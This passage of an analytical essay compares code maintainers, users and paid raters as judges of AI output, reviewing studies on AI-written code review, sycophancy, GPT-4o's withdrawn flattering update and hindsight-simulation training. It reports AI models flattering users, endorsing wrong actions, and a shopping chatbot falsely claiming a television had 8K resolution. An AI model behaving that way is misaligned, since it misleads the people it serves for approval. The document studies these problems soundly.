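The human authors had usually revised their changes after reviewers commented, whereas each model had a single attempt, so the comparison doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. It also found signs that the gap was growing over time, but the trend was weak, and for scikit-learn the gap was shrinking.

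Only some of the rejections concern later upkeep. Maintainers chose from three main reasons for rejecting a change: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The first two are existing faults that the tests missed. Poor quality includes wordy code and code that ignores the project's conventions, which can make later work harder but can also just annoy the reader. METR's categories don't separate these effects, so a misplaced blank line and a second routine for calculating discounts can both be recorded as poor quality.

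OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can also reject working solutions that differ from it. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem.

A comparison with outside experts would be more useful for anyone hiring raters. METR's staff had reviewed test-passing changes in an earlier study, but the human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. No outsider reviewed the changes that the four maintainers saw, so a good contract programmer with access to the same code might have rejected most of the changes they rejected.

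### Later upkeep, review effort and dislike of AI

Reviewers' explanations show more clearly what worries them. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had reviewed code. A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), appears to cover the same respondents, so the two count as one survey.

In response to an open question, 158 of 225 people said that approving an AI-written change was harder than approving a human-written one. Their reasons concern different burdens, and one answer could give several reasons.

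| Reason | Share of the 158 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change ignores the project's context or unwritten rules | 40.5% | Faults now or later |
| Intent is unclear, or the submitter may not understand the change | 29.7% | Review effort, and later upkeep |
| Nobody to answer for the change or maintain it | 29.7% | Later upkeep, and review effort |
| Code looks right but is wrong | 29.1% | Faults that already exist |
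| Unnecessary complexity or duplication | 27.2% | Later upkeep |
| Too much code to review | 26.6% | Review effort |
| Weak or misleading tests | 15.8% | Review effort |
| Security or legal risk | 9.5% | Faults now or later |

These reviewers clearly think about later upkeep, though no more than about the effort of the review itself. One complained that AI tends to duplicate code and that this is hard to spot from the changed files alone, which is almost exactly the shop's problem.

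Reviewers who worry about upkeep may still spend little time on it. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by how much time each took. For AI-written changes, running the code moved up from an average rank of 6.0 to 4.9, while assessing design and maintainability moved down from about 4.8 to 5.3. Ranks don't measure minutes, so reviewers may spend as long on design as before. But if they are busy checking whether the code works, duplicated code that runs correctly may get less attention.

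In the companion paper, the drop in willingness to accept an AI system's changes was largest for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. About 52% of respondents said they would probably accept a human's refactoring without further explanation if it passed the automatic checks, but only 20% said so of an AI system's. Refactoring is the main way to reduce technical debt. Reviewers who distrust it may reject changes that would have saved them work later, although a refactoring that changes the code's behavior unnoticed would be worse than none.

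The survey is limited evidence about maintainers. Its background questions covered country, experience and exposure to AI-written changes, but not whether respondents maintained the code they reviewed. Respondents described their usual habits, and such descriptions can differ from what people do. In the questions about accepting a change without explanation, the version about human-written changes always came first, and the wording of the AI version specified *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences between answers to the two versions as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

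Open-source projects record actual decisions, but usually not the reasons for them. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for proposed changes that maintainers had labeled as slop, an insult for careless AI output. They found 1,786 in 76 projects, nearly all from the year before August 2026. Maintainers rarely merged these changes and typically closed them within three days.

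Most "slop" labels came with no stated reason. The reasons maintainers did give included concrete faults (such as a change that stopped the software from building), objections to AI on principle, and just a feeling that the code looked like AI. The label therefore doesn't show that a maintainer foresaw trouble. The labelled changes aren't representative of AI-written changes either, because the search could only find projects that use such words, and two projects accounted for 42% of the cases. Raskin and colleagues also report that slop mostly adds code, with the median change adding 33 lines and deleting 2. Adding code without deleting any can create duplicates, but most new features also follow this pattern.

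Dislike of AI probably doesn't explain METR's result, because the maintainers did not know which changes came from a model, though they may sometimes have guessed. Other evidence also suggests that reviewers don't object to AI itself. In the survey, 35% trusted AI-written changes at least as much as human ones, and 74% would probably accept a low-risk AI cleanup that passed its checks. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small revisions. Labeling a revision as human or AI had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complicated.

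Project rules are fairly permissive as well. A study by Hora and Robbes, which the companion paper summarizes, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a human to be involved. According to the same paper, Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. The projects that will have to maintain this code may not have anyone with time to read it.

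### Knowing the code and having to live with it

In the survey, 34% of respondents wanted the submitter of an AI-written change to state that they could explain and maintain it, compared with 16% for a human-written change. Such a statement covers both the submitter's understanding of the change and their stake in maintaining it. The share who asked for a named maintenance owner was slightly lower for AI-written changes (13%) than for human-written ones (14%), so respondents may have mainly wanted someone who understood the code.

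A comparison between maintainers and contract raters has the same problem. If maintainers reject more duplicated functions, it may be because they would have to merge the copies later, or because they remember that the function already exists.

The shop example shows how either could be enough. Checking the rest of the code cost 3, so it was worthwhile for an owner who gained 5.1 but not for a paid rater who gained about 0.25. A rater who used to work on the shop's code would know where it handles discounts. Looking there might cost only 0.2, so this rater would check and find the duplicate despite having almost no stake. An owner who had just bought the shop and never seen the code would skip the check if finding her way around cost 6, even though she would bear the whole loss.

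| | Will not maintain the change | Will maintain the change |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the code | Most contract raters | A developer who has just inherited the project |
| Knows the code | METR's four maintainers | Maintainers in their daily work |

METR's maintainers belong in the bottom left because their decisions were hypothetical. They reviewed old problems in a private copy of the project, and nothing they accepted would reach the real one. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers judged their reviews to be high quality. They were still much stricter than the tests, so people can apply demanding standards to changes they don't expect to maintain.

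That doesn't rule out an effect of having a stake in the code. METR had asked the maintainers to review as they would in real life, and they may have formed their standards over years of repairing other people's shortcuts. They may also keep those standards long after they stop maintaining the code. The bonus could also have rewarded finding fault. But if past experience of repairing bad code is what makes the difference, a developer could hire former maintainers as raters without giving them any stake in how the code turns out.

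None of these studies varies only whether the rater will own the code later. The closest is a 2018 study by Amanatidis and colleagues, mentioned by Becker and colleagues, in which developers were more willing to recommend fixing technical debt when the code belonged to somebody else's project. Owners also have to do the repairs, so the study varied who does the work now along with who benefits later. This could explain why having a stake in the code seemed to have the opposite of its expected effect.

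A rater choosing between the two discount functions is in the outsider's position, because the programmer, not the rater, has to make the extra edit in another file that Answer B requires. If raters give little thought to that effort, having no stake could even lead them to prefer Answer B, provided they know it is more maintainable.

A cleaner experiment would use several maintainers of one project. Before each review, a random draw would decide whether the reviewer or a colleague would maintain the change for a year if it was accepted. Everyone would know the code about equally well, so a difference in how many files they opened or how many duplicates they caught would suggest that responsibility for the change affected the review. To test the effect of knowledge, the researchers could give half of a group of contractors a short note on where related code lives, without changing their pay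 or responsibilities. If the note made contractors judge like maintainers, a developer could get most of the benefit by writing better notes.

More rejections alone would not prove that the future owners judged better. Maintainers do the upkeep but often get little of the benefit of a change. If they turn down a useful fix, the users waiting for it lose more than the maintainers do. In the shop, a maintainer might reject answer A and ask the programmer for a better solution, leaving customers without discounts for a week. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much trouble the second routine would have caused, which a reviewer can only estimate at the time of the review.

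## Users who rate advice they will live with

METR's maintainers knew their code, but nothing they approved would reach the real project. By contrast, someone who asks an assistant about their own job offer will be out of work if they accept it and the company closes. Chat services often let users rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can train on those ratings. These users will live with the results of the advice, but a warm, unhesitating yes also makes them feel better, and they usually rate it while that feeling is fresh.

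### What a full stake adds

Reassuring advice comforts a user immediately, while any loss from following it comes later. Present bias is the extra weight people put on what happens now. It can therefore distort a user's rating even if it hardly affects that of a paid rater, who gets little from reassurance meant for someone else.

Suppose the warm yes gives the user 10 more units of relief today than the answer that asks about the company's money. Suppose also that there is a one-in-four chance both that the company closes after seven months and that the questions would have kept the user out of it, saving them a loss of 60 units. With δ at 0.99 a month, as in the shop example, that risk is equivalent to a loss of about 14 units today, before any present bias.

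| | Value of the warm yes over the questions | Prefers |
|---|---|---|
| User, stake 1, β = 1 | 10 − 14.0 = −4.0 | The questions |
| User, stake 1, β = 0.5 | 10 − 7.0 = 3.0 | The warm yes |
| Paid rater, stake 0.05, β = 0.97 | 0.05 × (10 − 13.6) = −0.2 | The questions |

The two users agree about the risk but prefer different answers. The paid rater's β is Kölle and Wenner's estimate for choices made on another person's behalf, and it leads to the more far-sighted rating despite the tiny stake. But with so little at stake, a slightly more enjoyable read could reverse that rating. The example also generously assumes that a stranger can judge the risk as well as the user can.

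It is unclear how many users are like the second one. Present bias changes the choice here only if β is below about 0.72, and Kölle and Wenner estimated it at 0.91 for people's own work. But they studied tedious tasks, and someone frightened of a big decision may crave reassurance much more than they dread an hour of encoding words.

A present-biased user should also change their mind between planning and acting, as the shop owner did over her check. Asked on Monday what kind of answer they want when they bring up the job offer on Friday, they choose the questions, but on Friday they prefer the warm yes. ChatGPT lets users write standing instructions, so some could protect themselves by asking it in advance to be blunt. If they then gave its blunt answers a thumbs-down, that would be fairly good evidence of present bias. A single thumbs-up for a flattering answer would be weaker evidence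 because it could have many causes.

Even a patient user may give advice a hasty thumbs-up before making a careful decision, because the rating doesn't change what happens to them. Someone who plans to phone the company before resigning has good reason to make that call, but no reason to wait for it before rating the answer, or to come back and correct the rating afterwards.

### Flattery in imagined and real conflicts

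Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that users give higher ratings to answers that take their side. They studied sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. The 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

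In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person in a conflict from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either took the person's side or criticized them. In the other experiment, participants chose a real conflict from their own past and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI system instructed to treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified. Soon afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated the quality of what they had read.

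| Effect of a flattering reply compared with a critical one, on seven-point scales | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

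People who judged an imagined conflict were in much the same position as paid raters. They received $2.50 for a 12-minute survey, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Both they and people discussing their own lives preferred the flattering reply, so having a stake did not eliminate the preference.

It doesn't seem to have strengthened the preference either, although praise for oneself ought to be more enjoyable than praise for an imagined self. The effect on quality was smallest for people's own conflicts, but the difference from the first experiment could easily be due to chance. The experiments also differed in format, since an eight-round conversation is not much like a single reply, and people asked to imagine themselves in the conflict may have felt some of the flattery too. The results fit the claim that users are no more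 far-sighted than paid raters, but they don't show that users are worse.

Some participants were probably right to give the critical system a low score. They had recalled real, ambiguous disputes, and the system disapproved of whatever they had done, even though nobody had established that they were in the wrong. A neutral version would have helped, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as agreement.

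The flattering replies also affected what people believed. Participants often called the flattering system "objective" or "fair". A user who comes away convinced that they did nothing wrong expects no later harm, so they can rate the answer highly even if they care about the future as much as the present. This user lacks foresight, and the answer has made that worse. A user with present bias, by contrast, would suspect they owed an apology and enjoy the agreement anyway.

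The quality scores are consistent with both explanations. After the conversations about real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told participants that the experiment had assigned the system's opinion, which wasn't a real judgment of them. A second rating at that point would have helped, because people misled by the flattery should have lowered their scores the most.

In a quarrel, a friend who never gets an apology also loses something, and a user with a full stake in their own side can have hardly any in their friend's. Cheng and colleagues looked at letters that participants had written to the other person. Of the participants who had received a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

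### Thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's training

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

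OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and user feedback probably made the shift worse because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. That is plausible, and the people who made the assessment could see the training data, but OpenAI didn't describe training the same model without the ratings to test it. It also didn't explain what the main signal consisted of, so the episode isn't a direct comparison between users and paid raters.

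Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt something was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called this the wrong decision. The testers wouldn't have to live with the advice, but they knew how the model was supposed to behave. In this case, that experience seems to have been more useful than having a stake in the advice, although the testers' vague unease fell short of predicting harm.

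Users may have liked the model because they gave too much weight to how pleasant it was to be agreed with, or because they didn't notice how one-sided it was. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change could help in either case, provided that users eventually notice how the advice has harmed them.

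A preference for agreement doesn't have to be strong to do damage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong habit. They considered prompts in which the user believes something false, so that an answer can either agree with the user or correct them. If all the agreeing answers get one score from the reward model and all the corrections get another, their result comes down to

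odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(k × gap)

where the gap is how many points ahead the agreeing answers are, and k is how hard training pushes the assistant towards high scores. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The reward model then puts it about 0.41 points ahead. If half of the assistant's answers agreed with the user before training, 60% will agree afterwards when k is 1, and about 88% when k is 5.

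The result also depends on how often the assistant agreed with false beliefs before training. If it had started at only 1%, the stronger training would have raised that to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues make the more general point that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly shifts.

This works the same way whoever gives the ratings. Replacing paid raters with users would reduce sycophancy only if users favored agreement less, and Cheng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that.

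### A second rating two days later

If instant ratings miss later costs, people should change some of them after using the answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to check this with a browser extension called BITE. It asked people to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on topics such as travel, shopping and homework, then watched for an email on the same topic that used many of the same words. When one appeared, BITE showed the person the old conversation and asked whether they would now rate it differently.

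Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

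Trust was the only dimension with a significant change. It fell in 32 of the 40 cases where it changed, and the average drop across all pairs was 0.38 points on a five-point scale. On every dimension, most changes made the answer look worse, as people worried about instant ratings would expect.

The clarity row shows how little data there is. All 29 changes were decreases, yet the result isn't significant. If those changes were independent, they would all go in the same direction by chance about four times in a billion. The usual approximation for this test gives a p-value of 0.068 when there are only four differences, all in the same direction. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore seem to have averaged each person's ratings before testing, and perhaps only four people became less happy with the clarity of the answers. The p-value of 0.083 for harmfulness is what three equal differences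 would give. The trust result wouldn't remain significant after a simple correction for five tests.

The second question asked people whether they would rate the answer differently, which may itself have encouraged them to revise. If the first ratings were mostly near the top of the scale, revised scores also had more room to fall than to rise. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how often the AI affirmed them. A comparison group that rated its conversations again after 44 hours, without any related email, would have shown how much of the change came from being asked twice.

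Participants mostly explained changes in their ratings by something they had since found out. A real estate agent, relying on ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, and one of them replied that it was no longer in force. Others ran the code they had been given or tried out ideas. Checking could also raise a rating. One participant read several papers after discussing a school project and then raised the scores for relevance and accuracy, though they also mentioned having more time to think.

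These accounts suggest a lack of foresight more than present bias. The real estate agent didn't know about the repeal and lowered the rating after learning of it. A present-biased user would already have known about the risk and lowered the rating once the reassurance wore off. Participants attributed their new opinions more to checking and results than to the passage of time, but people often believe in hindsight that they changed their minds for good reasons, so their explanations aren't conclusive.

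Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations. A student may find out within days that a homework answer was wrong, which suits a two-week study. If the student learned less by using the AI, that might not show until the exam. The job offer would take months to go wrong, and an email that used the same words wouldn't prove that the user had acted on the advice. BITE shows that researchers can collect a second rating in ordinary life and that a few people become less trusting within two days. It doesn't show how large the change would be for most users, or when the consequences take longer to appear.

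### When users have acted

Anthropic has a much larger set of conversations, in which a few users reported what happened after they followed the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's view of reality, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each type made up less than 0.1% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

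In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This is weak evidence of present bias. Someone who asks for a message to their ex-partner and gets a complete draft has received what they wanted, and a conversation with potential for harm may not have caused any. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have a lasting wish to defer to an adviser. Users also choose whether to rate, so people with strong feelings may be overrepresented.

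Users who had acted on what Claude told them reacted in very different ways. In about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had written or coached them on. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In about 50 other cases, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still believed the theories.

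The people who regretted their messages would probably rate the advice lower after sending them than before. Some may have had doubts and accepted the easy answer anyway, which would fit present bias, though people can also remember doubts they never had once a message has gone badly. The people who believed the conspiracy theories might give a thumbs-up both times. They had a full stake in the outcome and had already suffered some of the consequences, but they didn't connect these with bad advice, so asking them again later wouldn't correct the rating.

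These cases are rare. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270, and signs that they had adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048%. The true numbers are probably higher, since somebody who regrets a message has little reason to tell Claude. Claude's severity labels were also approximate. They were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

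Researchers who run a randomized trial don't have to wait for users to come back. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, which differed in how cautious, practical and personal their advice was. A control group chatted about hobbies. Everyone answered questions about their well-being before and after the conversation, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

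By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. But 59.5% of the control group said the same, which suggests that a "yes" may sometimes mean very little. Still, people followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice, and even 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe had acted on what GPT-4o told them.

Luettgau and colleagues report that receiving advice temporarily lowered well-being and made no long-term difference compared with chatting about hobbies. This bears mainly on users' foresight, since they presumably followed the advice because they expected it to help, yet on average it made no difference to how they felt a few weeks later. But a measure of general well-being can miss specific benefits. Someone could write a much better job application or finally see a doctor without feeling any different within three weeks.

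The trial also doesn't fit the simplest account of present bias, in which advice feels good now and does harm later. In the trial, advice felt slightly worse at first, perhaps partly because people enjoy talking about their hobbies more than their problems, and it made no difference later. The trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, long before the update that OpenAI withdrew, and a filter replaced any reply that looked harmful, so it can't show what happens to people who take flattering or reckless advice. An average near zero could also hide benefits to some users and harm to others.

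### Why users are still worth asking

A user weighing the job offer knows how long their savings would last, who depends on their income and how they coped the last time they were out of work. No paid rater could learn all this from one message. The right amount of risk depends on these facts and on what the user wants from life.

The British trial gives some indirect evidence that such details matter. When GPT-4o had access to personal information, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. People who got personalized advice also reported higher well-being than those who got impersonal advice. If an assistant gives better advice when it knows more about a person, a rater who knows nothing about that person will probably find the advice harder to judge.

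Users also reject some of the advice they read. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI system when it came with bad reasons. Flattery is harder to resist because it can come with good-sounding reasons, but users who reject badly argued advice are at least paying attention to more than its tone.

When the consequences arrive quickly, users may be the best raters. They run the code, try the recipe or get a correction from a colleague. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean something went wrong. User feedback was also among the signals it monitored in the two days after releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The small group of users who tested the model beforehand had liked it, but wider use made the flattery obvious within a weekend.

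The pleasure of an answer can also be a good reason to rate it highly. Someone who has already resigned and can't go back may get comfort from an encouraging reply, while a list of doubts would only upset them. Their thumbs-up doesn't record that they had already decided, but it would be misleading only if the reward model learned from it to encourage people who are still deciding.

Unlike other raters, the user with the job offer will see the outcome, but too late for an instant rating. On the day of the conversation, they know their own finances but no more about the company's than anyone else does. The service could ask such users to rate the advice again seven months later, when they know what happened, although some will have stopped using the service and others will blame the advice for bad luck. A developer could also simulate the outcome for raters instead of waiting for it.

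Even then, a later rating might not help with the duplicated discount function. The programmer who asked for the function may have been happy with it for eight months and then moved to another team. The colleague who has to merge the two routines was never part of the conversation, so the service would have no reason to ask them for a rating.

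## Showing raters the outcome or paying them by it

The rater who picked the duplicated discount function never hears about the two prices that customers see eight months later. A developer could show the rater that outcome, which would give the rater foresight, or tie the rater's pay to it, which would give the rater a stake. Researchers have tested the first remedy on people and found large effects. The second has problems of delay, luck and blame, as a small calculation shows. Some developers have begun to train on what users do with an answer after they get it, which requires no rater.

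### A simulated customer and a simulated purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main test uses a shopping chatbot. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and has three options but can't see their features. The chatbot has the full list of features and prices. Training then goes through five steps:

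1. The customer consults the chatbots of two different stores.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of the three televisions or nothing.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome. With "partial" hindsight, the customer learns whether the television has the required feature. With "oracle" hindsight, they get the full set of information.
4. The rater, who now knows the conversations and the outcomes, picks the better service.
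5. The developer trains the chatbot on that choice, either through a reward model or directly.

Conventional training skips step 3, so the rater has only the conversations to go on.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, made all of these training choices. It played the customer, the rater and the world model, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, restaurants and online courses). To compare its judgments with people's, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten shopping scenarios. The model chose the same store as the majority in all ten, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would do the same about once in twenty attempts. Liang and colleagues don't mention showing these people any outcomes, so the check may apply only to the model's immediate ratings.

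### Keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulation

The method depends on the difference between two estimates of how good an answer is:

- Foresight value is the benefit that the rater expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
- Hindsight value is the benefit that the world model expects, given what it knows without the conversation.

In one published example, option A costs $1,860 and option C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. Option B costs $1,010, and its resolution isn't specified. The conventionally trained chatbot claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended C.

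Liang and colleagues give a score of −1 if the customer buys a product without the required feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. For any other purchase, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A rater who believes the chatbot therefore gives the purchase of B a foresight value of 1. If only one in three televisions with no stated resolution turns out to be 8K, buying B has a hindsight value of −0.33 and buying C has a hindsight value of 0.90. The value for C is below 1 because B would sometimes have been a cheaper way to get 8K.

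Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. If it were included, the world model might simulate an 8K television because the chatbot claimed there was one. B's hindsight value would then return to 1, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying. The world model can still be wrong about televisions, but what the chatbot tells the customer can't add to its errors.

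Even a weak world model was good enough in these simulations. When Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model, trained on immediate ratings, its customers' average score was −0.71. Hindsight from the large world model raised the score to 0.18, and hindsight from Llama-2-7B itself raised it to 0.12.

Keeping the two apart removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead, but it doesn't correct the world model's mistakes. If a world model consistently underestimated how often shops change their discount rules, raters would keep seeing good outcomes for answer A, the new function, and the assistant would keep duplicating code.

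### What 200 people did with the outcome

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to test two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant received a product requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

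| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. But people who used the conventionally trained one scored below 0 on average, and buying nothing would have scored 0. Their first ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out, whereas first ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot did predict the result.

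All participants received a flat $1.10 for about five minutes. None paid for a television or took one home, so they had no more at stake at the second rating than at the first. Information alone lowered the average rating by 1.09 points. Rating twice can't explain the drop, because people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot also rated twice and hardly changed their scores. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' follow-up ratings came after real events but had no such comparison group. Present bias is also an unlikely explanation, since the purchase was imaginary and over within minutes.

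The study also gave raters the information, and being given it can be enough even for a rater with a stake of 0.05, as in the shop example. It doesn't show whether the study's raters would have looked up the television's resolution themselves. The standard was also unusually clear. Someone who needs 8K and has just read that the television doesn't have it can lower the rating without much thought.

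### Outcomes that are harder to simulate

Raters who see only part of the outcome can still miss a cost. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. A rater who learned only that the racks were adjustable would have had no complaint, because that information didn't show that the customer had overpaid by $180.

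Time can hide costs in the same way. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error from stopping a simulation after N periods:

largest error = γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor per period and R is the gap between the best and worst result possible in one period. Stopping a simulation early does no harm when the result arrives almost at once, as it does with a television, but it can when problems develop slowly. With γ at 0.99 a month, a simulation that stops after a year could still miss up to 88% of the largest possible difference between two answers, and it would have to run for nearly six years to bring that down to half. This is a worst case, and most code does not cause all its problems in year five, but the formula does not guarantee that a short simulation is enough.

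The earlier job offer example also involves chance, since the warm yes brought 10 units of relief and a one-in-four chance of an avoidable loss of 60. Suppose each rater sees one simulated future. In three out of four futures, the company survives and the yes looks better. Each comparison records which answer won but not how much was at stake, so the reward model scores the yes about 1.1 points higher, even though the questions are the better answer on average.

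A developer could avoid this by showing each rater several futures at once, such as three in which the job lasts and one in which the user is out of work by the autumn. Somebody still has to estimate the odds, and nobody can look up when a young company will run out of money the way they can look up a television's resolution in a chatbot's product list. Liang and colleagues accept that complex, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulation.

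For the discount function, a coding agent could make next year's change to the discount rule in both versions of the shop's code, then show the rater how much work each one took. This seems practical if the agent can see the whole project. The difficulty is choosing which change to simulate. If the simulation includes every conceivable change, raters will learn to favor elaborate code built for changes that never happen.

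### A bonus that arrives a year later

In the shop example, the paid rater needed a stake of at least about 0.59 to make it worthwhile to check the rest of the code. A bonus for good results could provide that stake.

If one unit in the example is one dollar, checking costs the rater $3 in time and tedium. The developer promises a bonus if the function the rater picks has caused no trouble after twelve months. Answer A has a 0.2 chance of having the flaw, so a rater who picks it without checking gets the bonus four times in five, while a rater who checks always gets it. Checking therefore raises the rater's expected payment by 20% of the bonus, and the bonus must be more than $15 for that gain to exceed the $3 cost. Real conditions raise that figure.

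| Added condition | Share of the incentive that survives | Smallest bonus that makes the check worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None: immediate payment, no bad luck | 100% | $15.00 |
| Twelve months' delay, at 0.99 a month | 89% | $16.92 |
| Present bias, with β = 0.9 | 90% | $18.80 |
| Chance: one good function in five runs into unrelated trouble | 80% | $23.50 |
| Attribution: the shop traces only half of the flaw's trouble to the function | 50% | $47 |
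| Leaving: half of the raters have gone and forfeit the bonus | 50% | $94 |

Delay adds the least to the required bonus, although it is the most obvious problem. It might matter more in practice, since the loan officers in Cole and colleagues' study responded less to performance pay when it arrived later. Attribution and staff turnover each double the required bonus, and it is optimistic to assume that half of the raters stay for a year when their projects can end without warning.

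With a $94 bonus, a rater who always checks would collect it 40% of the time, so the developer would pay about $38 per comparison for a check that costs the rater $3 and saves a patient owner 5.1. If the developer could confirm from a search log that the rater had looked for existing discount code, it could pay $3 for the search instead. That incentive is weaker in one respect, because a bored rater can open a file without reading it.

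Some of these costs are avoidable. A contract could pay raters even after they have left, which would bring the bonus back down to $47. A developer could also follow up only one comparison in a hundred and multiply the bonus by a hundred. That would greatly reduce the follow-up work, but the expected total paid in bonuses would stay the same, and most raters would probably prefer a steady wage to a small chance of a large bonus.

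A good rating may be worth more than one shop's savings, because the reward model applies what it learns to other people's code. That could justify a large bonus. But thousands of ratings train the same model, which makes it harder to tell how much each one contributed. If a thousand raters shared a bonus based on how the finished assistant performed, an afternoon of careful rating would hardly change a rater's own pay.

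There may also be no outcome to base raters' pay on. A developer can generate two answers just to have them compared, and if nobody uses either, neither can cause trouble. Even when somebody uses the answer raters preferred, the results of the other remain unknown.

Finally, a bonus for avoiding trouble differs from an owner's stake because it ignores benefits. A rater could earn it by always choosing the answer that does less, and refusing to write any code would be safest. To match the owner's stake, the developer would have to reward the 10 that A brings immediately as well as penalize the 40 it may lose.

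### Bonuses for consistent ratings

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, design bonuses for raters but don't tie them to later results. They call the finished model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for one rater's effort. They cite earlier theoretical work that bases pay on a model's accuracy, but that work defines effort as collecting more data and assumes every label is correct.

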